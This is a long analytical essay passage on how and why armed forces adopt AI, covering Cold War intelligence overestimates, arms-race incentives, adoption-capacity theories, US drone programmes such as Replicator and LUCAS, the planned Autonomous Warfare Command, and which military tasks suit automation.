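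In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed none of the new Bison bombers. A history of the aircraft on the C&E Museum's website says the photographs allowed the White House to turn down the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s. The dispute continued anyway, because the CIA had to hide the source of its lower figures.

The missile gap followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of studies and declassified documents, describes how American agencies made estimates from incomplete information. In 1960 the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, estimated that the Soviets would have about 200 ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy estimated about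 50, and the CIA's figure was in between. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged overestimates by boasting of mass production.

Satellite photographs then showed that most of the suspected launch sites were not launch sites. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The Air Force's intelligence chief still estimated about 50, partly because he considered Soviet foreign policy aggressive. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian found that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers at one complex. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably by 1959.

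By then the United States had already acted on the fear. According to the CIA's study, the Soviet successes of 1957 led it to start or speed up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack at the same time. The mistake was slow to correct because analysts had to photograph every likely area before they could show that there were no other missile sites.

These episodes are poor evidence against the second premise, because they don't show that a rival will leave a useful weapon alone. The Soviet Union did want ICBMs, and a later American estimate gave it more than 200 launchers by the middle of 1964. The alarmists correctly expected a Soviet buildup but were wrong about its speed and size. The episodes are good evidence that governments exaggerate a rival's lead and hurry as a result. They also show that a government can slow down when it learns more, as the White House did over the B-52s.

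The same mistake would be easier to make with AI. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software running in it or what officers do with the results. American commentators called the release of a strong Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, a "Sputnik moment", though a good chatbot is weak evidence of what the Chinese military can do. Scharre warns in the CNAS version of his article that states that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing. In the two-state example, believing in a race raises p, which pushes a state towards adopting, and skipping tests raises c, which makes that choice worse.

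### Who pays when military AI fails

Sullivan argues that armed forces lack the constraints that slow AI adoption elsewhere. Commanders value speed because they have to plan for the worst an enemy might do and don't know how much AI will help that enemy. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treats being slow as riskier than being imperfect. A hospital, by contrast, has no enemy waiting to exploit its caution, and its doctors may be liable for harm if they follow an unproven tool.

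Other people also bear much of the harm from military errors. Taxpayers pay for projects that fail. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which Sullivan takes as a sign that the Pentagon can absorb losses no business would accept. Civilians suffer when a strike goes wrong. In Ukraine, the government-backed body Brave1 lets foreign arms companies test their products at the front and get performance data in real time, while Ukrainians bear the risks.

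Finally, secrecy makes failures harder to detect. A judge can notice when a chatbot invents a legal case, and applicants can sue when hiring software discriminates. But outsiders can't examine a classified targeting system in the same way, and the US government can keep evidence out of court as a state secret. Armed forces also have reasons to record a doubtful strike as a success. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

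In effect, he argues that governments see a smaller c than the real one. Suppose the total cost of a system is 1.5, but 0.7 of it falls on foreign civilians. A government that counts only the remaining 0.8 will adopt the system regardless of what its rival does, whereas counting the full 1.5 would have left it a choice. If secrecy hides some failures from the government's own leaders, the cost will look smaller still.

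The Ukrainian example is weaker than Sullivan suggests. The foreign companies do pass their risks on to others, but Ukraine is risking its own soldiers and citizens. It accepts high risks because it is fighting for survival, which supports the argument that rivalry puts pressure on states more than the claim that outsiders are the ones harmed. An army whose software fails in battle loses its own people and perhaps the war. The harm falls mostly on others when a strong force bombs a weak one from a distance, as the United States and Israel have done.

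In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to spread slowly in civilian life and transform economies over decades. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations may have to rearrange themselves around it. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

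Narayanan and Kapoor expect even more delay where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also say they expect slow effects even if AI itself keeps improving quickly, so the rapid advances of 2026 alone do not refute them.

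Sullivan presents military AI as the exception to this view, and says that Narayanan and Kapoor recognise it as one. They treat it only as a possible exception, and leave it out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need separate study. But their account of races helps Sullivan's case. They find that companies neglect safety when someone else pays for accidents, as American meatpackers and steamboat owners once did, and that the race stops when regulators make the companies pay. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents do most harm at home.

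The history of Maven fits both views in part. Nine years passed between the start of the project and the campaign over Iran, and analysts abandoned the early software. This is about the pace Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the military used language models in a major war less than a year and a half after first adding them to Maven. Building the system and winning officers' trust seems to have been the slow part, after which the military could add new models quickly. Sullivan's warning applies best to forces that already have a system their officers trust.

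Competition doesn't always stop states from being careful. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that American nuclear researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis at the height of the Cold War, while the United States was trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. The paper argues that AI systems for defence should meet the safety thresholds that grew out of that work, and that weaker thresholds would harm national security. If so, much of the harm from unsafe military AI would fall on the state that adopts it, and a government that understood this would have a selfish reason to be careful.

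### Adopting AI and using it well

Competition may also reward how well a state uses a new technology. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany used them more systematically in the Second. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that a state can make a breakthrough and still fall behind if it fails to build the new capability into its operations. Germany still lost the Second World War, so using one weapon well is not enough to win. Scharre similarly describes the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition" whose outcome will depend on whose organisational culture can take up the technology.

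War is the hardest test of how well a force uses its equipment, but major powers rarely fight each other. In peacetime, governments mostly compare what they can see, such as budgets, contracts and numbers of users. A general who reports that two million people have tried a chatbot looks successful whether or not it has improved their work. Peacetime rivalry is therefore likely to produce a lot of adoption, some of it useless, and a force may not learn which parts are useless until it has to fight.

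Using AI well can also mean keeping it out of some decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues call large-scale production of drones and robots a "near-inevitable" step for any state that wants to defend itself, and they want AI in command systems too. But they insist on explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. They worry that officers will otherwise click "accept" by reflex, and that automated forces could start a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it. A state that stumbled into such a war would be worse off than if it had kept a person in charge.

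## Why armed forces differ in how fast they can adopt AI

Competition can make a government want a new technology without making its armed forces able to use it. In the mid-19th century, all the countries of Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move an army quickly. The others then reorganised to do the same. The example comes from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official whose adoption-capacity theory is the best-known account of why some forces take up an innovation and others don't.

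### Money and organisational capital

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that two requirements govern how a military innovation spreads, and he applies this theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The first requirement is financial intensity, which depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether a force can borrow from commercial technology or must pay for something with only military uses. The second is organisational capital, meaning a force's ability to change how it works. An innovation requires a lot of organisational capital if it changes what the force sees as its main job or threatens its highest-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

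The two requirements give four combinations:

| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads fast, so the first user's lead is short | Young and flexible organisations gain, even poor ones (suicide bombing) |
| **Expensive** | Rich states adopt and pull further ahead (nuclear weapons) | Very few adopt, and their lead lasts (aircraft carriers) |

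Of these cases, suicide bombing is the most useful for separating the effect of money from that of organisation, because it costs almost nothing. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, did not. Horowitz attributes this to the organisational changes they would have had to make.

He acknowledges that the theory risks being circular, since it explains nothing if the only way to learn whether an army has organisational capital is to see whether it adopts the innovation. He therefore looks for signs that an analyst can check beforehand. A force should find change easier if it is young, spends heavily on research and has a broad idea of its own purpose.

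### Who adopted the aircraft carrier

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Its admirals had made their careers on battleships, which were the best in the world, so they treated the carrier as a base for planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to see that a carrier could be a mobile airfield whose planes did the attacking. They fought this way in the Pacific from 1941.

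Most navies could not use aircraft carriers well even after everyone knew the right way to use them. The ships are very expensive, and it is hard to learn to launch and recover planes at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet. According to Horowitz, the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and China had worked at it for two decades by 2018 and was only beginning to become competent.

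Some of the other navies gave up competing at sea, and some relied on an alliance with the United States. Many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at a much lower price. These choices matter for the argument about inevitability because Dafoe's theory implies that such states had to adopt carriers or lose ground. Although the carrier was a superior technology for 80 years, most states found an alternative to both.

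An earlier naval case shows how an old advantage can become a burden. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, the ship made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had fewer old battleships to replace, so it could narrow the gap, although it never closed it.

The theory fits these cases well, but Horowitz already knew them when he developed it. AI is a better test because he made his predictions in advance. In 2018 he wrote that Project Maven would be fairly easy for the American military to adopt, since software that sorts drone footage takes nothing away from high-status officers and doesn't change how the services are organised. He expected much more resistance to uses of AI that would replace a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap machines. The Pentagon had already decided against production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from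 and land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

Eight years later, Horowitz's forecast looks broadly right. Maven is in wide use. GenAI.mil, which requires even less organisational change, reached 1.5 million users in about six months, according to Nichols (2026), *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Drones that fight without a pilot remain rare. But the technology for such drones is also less mature, so a forecast based only on technical maturity would have been the same.

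### Skills that money cannot quickly buy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think that Horowitz and most other scholars underestimate how hard it is to copy advanced weapons. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) they argued that producing such a weapon requires laboratories, test sites and experience that a country can't readily borrow from its civilian industries. Using it also requires supporting infrastructure, such as communications links and trained analysts. They examined three kinds of drone and found that even the United States, Britain, France and Germany had struggled to produce or adopt them. In a 2019 article they added that copying has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Imperial Germany could match British battleships within a few years, whereas China, with far better access to foreign designs, had great difficulty matching America's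 F-22 fighter.

If the Gillis are right, a force can have the money and the will to reorganise and still fail because nobody in the country knows how to build the system it wants. The war in Ukraine has only partly confirmed this. Cheap drones have spread much faster than a reader of the Gillis' 2016 article would have expected, and Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year. Yet both countries depend on Chinese parts, and most of the drones are simple and remotely piloted. The argument holds up better for the complex aircraft that the article was mainly about.

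How fast an armed force can adopt AI depends on which parts it has to make itself. It can license or download a language model, and copying software costs almost nothing. But it needs engineers who understand both the software and the war to adapt the model to secret data, run it on a battlefield where signals are jammed, and fix it when the enemy changes tactics.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, makes the more basic objection that Horowitz's theory was designed for particular innovations such as the carrier, which a navy either has or lacks. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that improves continually and finds uses across the whole economy. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies affect armed forces broadly but late, often through the civilian economy, and favour countries with a strong industry in the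 technology.

Military electrification shows why the effects arrive late. Navies put electric lights on warships in the 1870s and 1880s, then added motors to turn gun turrets and lift shells over the following decades. Armies used field telephones heavily in the First World War, and radar was ready only just before the Second. Each use needed its own equipment, specialists and changes to how people fought. No navy made a single decision to adopt electricity, and for the same reason it makes little sense to ask whether an army has adopted AI.

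In his later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that how well a country does this depends less on leading in invention than on having many ordinary engineers who can apply inventions. In the late 19th century, Germany had the more celebrated scientists, but the United States trained far more mechanical engineers and spread new machinery through more of its industry.

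Horowitz accepts part of this. He himself compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and says his theory needs adapting to it. But the comparison may understate how fast AI can spread. Electricity required new power stations and wiring, whereas people can use a chatbot on the computers they already have. The quick growth of GenAI.mil suggests that AI can spread widely much faster than electricity did. Using it in depth is likely to bring back the old delays, because people then have to change how they work.

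### Eight barriers in one rich military

The United States is a good place to look for the effects of organisation, because it has more money than any other military. If money were the main constraint, it should adopt almost everything first. Steckler set out to explain why it often doesn't. He used autonomous drones as his case, drew on his own service in Army aviation, and interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, the arms industry and universities. He sorted what he found into eight overlapping barriers:

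| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power for the best models |
| Cultural inertia | Even Ukrainian commanders at first looked down on cheap drones as low-tech |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed a drone and a different office managed its munition |
| Political obstacles | Congress stopped the Air Force from retiring an outdated drone for more than a decade |
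| Industrial challenges | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earths |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew in 2013 and was not cleared for operations until 2019 |
| Integration complexities | A warship's captain put off an AI software update while fighting the Houthis in 2024, unsure how it would work in combat |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots have waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

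Culture, bureaucracy, integration and oversight all fall under what Horowitz calls organisation. The technical and industrial barriers are closer to what the Gillis describe. Politics has no obvious place in either theory, though politicians decide which old systems a force may stop paying for.

This case study was written by a former insider, cites fewer than a dozen interviewees in its notes, and does not measure how many months each barrier adds. Drones are also among the hardest things to adopt, as Steckler says, so the list will overstate the difficulty of adopting office software. The study is useful for its detail on particular programmes. Even a change that involves no technology can be slow. The Army began to develop a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.

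### The Apache and the Shadow

In 2006 an Army unit in Iraq called Task Force ODIN tried pairing drones with Apache attack helicopters. The retired colonel who commanded the aviation brigade says missions succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time with the pairing, compared with 80 per cent when the aircraft worked alone. The task force used both armed and unarmed drones, chose between them according to the mission and kept upgrading them.

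The Army then made the experimental arrangement standard, but lost most of what had made it work. From 2014 it put Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones in the same squadrons, mainly to fill a gap left by the retirement of an old scout helicopter. It picked the Shadow because the drone was familiar and could pass control to an Apache pilot. The drones were there to find targets for the helicopters, and one officer spoke of moving drone operators towards a "gun pilot mentality".

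The two aircraft were badly matched. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its faulty link to the helicopters also added work for crews who were already busy. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow as a simple scout. But a former operator told Steckler that aviation units saw it as "just a liability", and some left theirs at home when they deployed to combat.

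Nevertheless, the programme ran until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers who reported success got promoted, and those lower down had few ways to say that it was failing. Steckler's own squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in late 2024, months after announcing that it would end.

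Horowitz's theory explains the first half of this story, in which helicopter pilots kept drones in a junior role, better than the second, in which the Army kept using an innovation that didn't work. A force with little organisational capital may be slow both to take up good ideas and to drop bad ones, so the number of innovations it has adopted is a poor measure of how well it adapts. However, the case does not separate the effects of culture from those of the equipment. The Shadow was an ageing aircraft, and the pilots might have accepted a drone designed for the job.

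### Replicator and LUCAS

The Biden administration launched the Replicator initiative in 2023 to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had already performed poorly against Russian jamming. Most of the expendable drones Ukraine uses cost less than $1,000.

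Replicator had support from the top of the Pentagon, so a lack of will there can't explain the result. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, chose to use the services' existing funds instead of asking for a separate budget, to avoid creating new bureaucracy. Two officials who worked on the initiative told Steckler that because the money came through the Army, Navy and Air Force, the services insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Replicator also brought no new doctrine, so units received drones with no guidance on how to fight with them. American industry could not have built thousands of cheap drones quickly in any case.

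By contrast, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. The contract came through a programme the Pentagon set up in 2022 to get new products to the forces quickly. The department could evidently move fast under the same laws and with much the same culture.

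LUCAS was easy to adopt for several reasons. Its makers copied the Shahed, an Iranian drone already proven in two wars, so nobody had to argue about whether the idea worked. It was cheap enough to risk. It also required little change from the force that received it, since a drone that flies to a target and explodes does much the same job as a cruise missile. In Horowitz's terms it is a cheap innovation that needs little reorganisation, and the design spread from Iran to Russia to the United States much as he would predict. Whether SpektreWorks can produce it in large numbers is unclear. LUCAS also shows only how fast the Pentagon can buy a drone, and buying is a small part of learning to fight with autonomous ones.

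### The steps that software leaves alone

Adopting AI for one step of a process can also speed up the whole process much less than it speeds up that step. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes from the first sighting to the explosion, and staff spend 40 of those minutes identifying the target. If AI makes identification 50 times faster, that step takes 0.8 minutes, but the other steps still take 20. The strike then takes 20.8 minutes, which is about 2.9 times faster. Even instant identification would make it only three times faster, because the other steps would still take 20 minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the force also halved the time for the other steps, the strike would take 10.8 minutes, about 5.6 times faster than the original 60.

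How much the software speeds up a strike depends heavily on how long rules and commanders delay clearance to fire, and that delay varies widely. Steckler writes that pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If clearance were the only other step, the same software would cut a strike with a five-minute wait from 45 minutes to under six, making it nearly eight times faster. With an hour's wait, it would cut the strike from 100 minutes to about 61, making it 1.6 times faster.

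This calculation covers one strike at a time. A headquarters that handles many strikes at once can still raise its daily total, as Maven's users did, if the people who approve them can keep up. Some of the delay is also worth keeping, because officers may be using it to check for civilians.

The US Army has twice tried to redesign its whole force around a new technology, and regretted it both times. In the late 1950s it rebuilt its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, replacing each division's three regiments with five smaller "battle groups" that could spread out so that one bomb would not destroy them all. This design, called the Pentomic Army, needed more long-range radios and armoured carriers than the Army had, and commanders found it hard to control so many scattered units. The Army began to abandon it in 1961.

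Future Combat Systems, which entered development in 2003, was to be a family of light vehicles, robots and drones joined by a network. The vehicles could have thin armour because their crews would know where the enemy was and could shoot first. In Iraq, the enemy was often a bomb buried in the road, which no network could detect. The software and radios were also far from ready. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled the vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion on the programme.

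The Army forced the Shadow, a new machine, into an old organisation, but in these two cases it reorganised for machines that did not yet exist. Slow adoption may therefore reflect good judgement rather than weak organisation. Task Force ODIN's method was better than all three, because it tried things on a small scale and changed the equipment and the tactics together.

### The United States, China and Ukraine

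American defence appropriations came to about $1 trillion in 2026. China's official budget in 2025 was about $250 billion, and most outside analysts believe it spends considerably more. Ukraine spent about $65 billion in 2024, around a third of its GDP, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If money alone determined progress in drones, the United States would be far ahead of Ukraine.

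But a weapon's financial intensity also depends partly on the buyer, because a dollar buys much more in some places than in others. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it paid its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of the American figure. One manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because American law restricts Chinese components in weapons. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month. When the Pentagon held a competition for cheap drones, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, a Ukrainian design won by over ten points out of 100.

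Ukraine's greatest organisational strength is how quickly soldiers' experience reaches the people who build the machines. A soldier told Steckler that when a system fails, "we simply stop using it". The US Army took more than ten years to do that with its Shadow drone. Ukraine also has more than 30 drone schools. Its weakness is disorder. Units jam their own drones, and engineers spend hours making new software work on both factory-made and hand-built aircraft.

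China has the strongest industrial position of the three. Its companies make over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and many of the parts used in drones made elsewhere. Steckler thinks China has also invested in means of spreading technology that the United States lacks, but Ding has argued that China is better at inventing technology than at getting ordinary organisations to use it. Both may be right, since a country can excel at mass production and still have trouble changing how its officers work.

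China's Communist Party can order a change across its whole armed forces and keep at it for years, as it has with aircraft carriers. But China's own military press has long complained of commanders who cannot judge a situation or make decisions without guidance, and the leadership has purged many senior officers since 2023. Nobody outside China knows whether AI would help such commanders or give them another reason to wait for instructions, and China's leaders may not know either, because they have no recent war to learn from.

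This ranking is provisional because only Ukraine has tested its adoption of AI against an enemy of comparable strength. But armed forces clearly rank very differently on money than on cheap drones.

### What war speeds up

Those who think military use of AI is inevitable can argue that all these barriers exist only in peacetime. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since cut that to as little as two weeks. Its senior commanders resisted small pilot-flown drones and later those guided by fibre-optic cable. They accepted them when the alternative was losing more ground, but by then Russia had gained an early advantage. If war removes these barriers, they affect only when a force adopts AI.

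Steckler agrees with much of this. In a total war with an equal such as China, he expects political obstacles to fall first and bureaucratic ones soon after. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor and gave it power to redirect industry. He expects cultural obstacles to last longer, until defeats force change.

He expects other barriers to remain. More money would help engineers, but might not solve the hardest technical problems. Factories would expand, but a country that has never learned to produce batteries, rare earths and basic chips in quantity can't do so on demand. Ukraine has tried for years to do without Chinese parts and has not managed it. Training and reorganisation would still be difficult however urgent the need, and commanders would still refuse equipment that put their own troops at too much risk. He also can't foresee leaders soon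 giving up their authority to approve the use of force.

Examples from other wars support his caution. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine. Ukraine needed them desperately, but the first did not arrive until August 2024, and its pilots took several more months to use them consistently. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when American soldiers were dying but the United States itself was safe, the Army and Marines took years to write a new doctrine and to get vehicles that could survive roadside bombs.

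War also changes which technology a force wants. Ukraine's two-week tests work because the drones are cheap and a person is flying them, so a failure does little harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a friendly unit for the enemy could do far more, and Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 even as AI features became more common. Steckler expects a total war to push the United States towards large numbers of simple machines too, instead of a few very advanced ones. A major war would therefore greatly speed up the adoption of new technology, though much of that technology might contain little AI.

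His account of such a war is a forecast, and it may be too pessimistic about software. An army can license a language model without having to obtain rare earths, and the American military used language models heavily against Iran in a war that did not threaten the survival of the United States. The remaining obstacles to adopting such tools are mostly a lack of trust and training.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

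On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed one under a four-star general in June, in its version of the annual defence bill, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

Hegseth's command is to have "service-like authorities", according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. An American combatant command normally directs forces that the services have recruited, trained and equipped. This one would do some of the equipping itself, and Hegseth wants it to handle both procurement and operations so that soldiers and engineers can improve machines together. Congress set a precedent in the 1980s when it gave Special Operations Command its own budget and buying powers. The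 services are also to create career paths for autonomy specialists.

These plans would address several of Steckler's complaints. Unlike Replicator, a command with its own buying powers would not have to use the services' contracts. Career paths in drones would give officers a reason to master them, whereas Army aviation rewarded officers who put helicopters first. Putting users and buyers in one organisation might have exposed the Shadow's faults within a year or two.

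The new command can't remove every barrier. A headquarters can't make batteries or improve the software on a small drone, and the announced plans include little about testing. Centralisation also doesn't guarantee that a programme will run on time or on budget. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, yet it has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the new command. Those components could help the services adopt the new methods or let them go back to their old ones.

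A team called Project Agincourt was still planning the command in early December 2026. Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version. The team had to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation. According to the memo, if Congress passes none, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. That would presumably leave the command weaker and easier for a successor to undo.

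Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army. Longbows were cheap, but archers needed years of practice to use them well, so a rival could not catch up just by buying bows. Drones that depend on skilled pilots have a similar drawback, so career paths for pilots may matter more than drone purchases.

Funding is also uncertain. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the command's start-up funds are to come from a reconciliation bill, which is outside the normal annual budget process, and that its passage is in doubt. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends $1.07 trillion for the department and criticizes slow buying and delays in applying battlefield lessons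 to training and doctrine. The committee calls for steady annual increases for drones and other priorities, and warns that progress will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

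## Whether AI will spread to every military task

A new command and steady budgets could remove many of the obstacles that Steckler describes. Even then, a force might leave AI out of some of its work, because AI suits some tasks much better than others. This is the main argument against ubiquity, the state in which every force relies on AI in every function:

1. Military tasks differ in how much useful data they produce, how much harm an error does, and how hard an enemy tries to deceive whoever does them.
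2. Relying on AI pays only where these conditions are favourable.
3. For some tasks, the conditions will stay unfavourable.
4. Therefore armed forces will rely on AI unevenly, however good it becomes.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second and third are harder to establish, and much of the case for them comes from economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay.

### Prediction and judgment

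*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting next week's fuel use. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but the choice also depends on how much a person minds getting wet or carrying the umbrella.

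The same holds for a strike. Suppose software gives a 90 per cent chance that a vehicle is an enemy missile launcher and a 10 per cent chance that it is a civilian lorry. If the only choice is whether to fire, firing makes sense when hitting a lorry would be less than nine times as bad as destroying a launcher would be good. The software provides the probabilities, but someone else has to make that comparison.

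Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for judgment, because somebody has to decide what to do about each prediction. The exception is judgment that people can settle in advance. Some medical diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so a computer could go straight from diagnosis to treatment. Treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient, so a doctor has to decide each time.

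They therefore expect full automation of many tasks in supply and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. People should keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and the goals are hard to agree on. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but need difficult judgments, so people and software will share the work. Automation is dangerous when the instruction is clear but the data are poor. A machine ordered to destroy tanks may fire on civilians or friendly troops if it has too little information to recognise its targets.

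*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) concludes that reliance on AI will make people more important in war. Exercises with Maven cast some doubt on this. They suggest that 20 people can now do targeting work that once took 2,000, so although each remaining person may matter more, the force needs far fewer of them.

### Why war is a hard place to automate

In his 2023 article, Lindsay argues that automation depends on stable institutions, meaning laws, technical standards and settled ways of working. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because its maps follow a standard format, future trips resemble past ones and everyone agrees what a completed trip is. War disrupts these conditions because the enemy lies and changes tactics, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for.

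Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. Such a task has well-defined inputs and outputs, large digital data sets and clear feedback. It does not require long chains of reasoning, a detailed explanation of the decision or physical dexterity. It tolerates some error, and it does not change quickly. Lindsay thinks war readily meets only the condition about error, and not even that one in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. He adds that if AI speeds up war, as its supporters expect, the situation will change faster and the training data will go out of date sooner.

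His historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its software. Parnas argued that programmers could not specify what the software had to do, because the Soviets could change their missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. He also argued that no one could test the system realistically beforehand. Other military software had become reliable because programmers flew out to ships and repaired it, but this war would be over within 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for repairs.

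Some of Lindsay's argument is out of date. Language models can now follow long chains of reasoning and draw on broad background knowledge, which makes one of his eight conditions less restrictive. He also joked that war "at machine speed" was always ten years away, but less than three years later American commanders were getting new target lists within minutes. He acknowledges, however, that no war is completely lawless and that armies are bureaucracies with standard procedures, and he expects AI to do best in the most routine work. American experience fits this so far, as far more people use office chatbots than use AI in combat.

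### Five tasks compared

The list below ranks five kinds of work by these tests, from most to least suitable for AI. The entries are rough because each kind of work contains many smaller tasks.

| Task | Useful data | Harm from one error | Enemy's scope for deception | Agreement on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Plentiful | Usually small | Limited | High |
| Image analysis | Plentiful | Small if a person checks it | Considerable | High |
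| Air defence | Good for known weapons | Very large | Considerable | High during an attack |
| Close combat | Scarce | Large | Constant | Partial |
| Campaign strategy | Very scarce | Potentially the whole war | Constant | Low |

Maintenance shows why militaries adopt AI in logistics first. Wood and colleagues describe aircraft that record engine temperatures, stresses on the frame and the weather they fly through. Software can combine these records with repair histories to forecast when a part will fail. If the forecast is wrong, mechanics may replace a sound part or have to repair a broken one, which is usually inconvenient and only sometimes disastrous. However, most of the records come from peacetime, and machines wear out differently in war.

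Image analysis also has plenty of data, but the enemy can tamper with what the camera sees. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. Steckler recounts a test in which US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. But decoys fool people too. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that AI can see through some camouflage that deceives the human eye, as long as engineers keep updating it with new footage.

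In air defence, radar provides good data and the laws of physics limit what a missile can do, but a mistake can be terrible. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under stress. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) also attributes the fatal error to the crew, but puts more weight on their lack of training for ambiguous signals.

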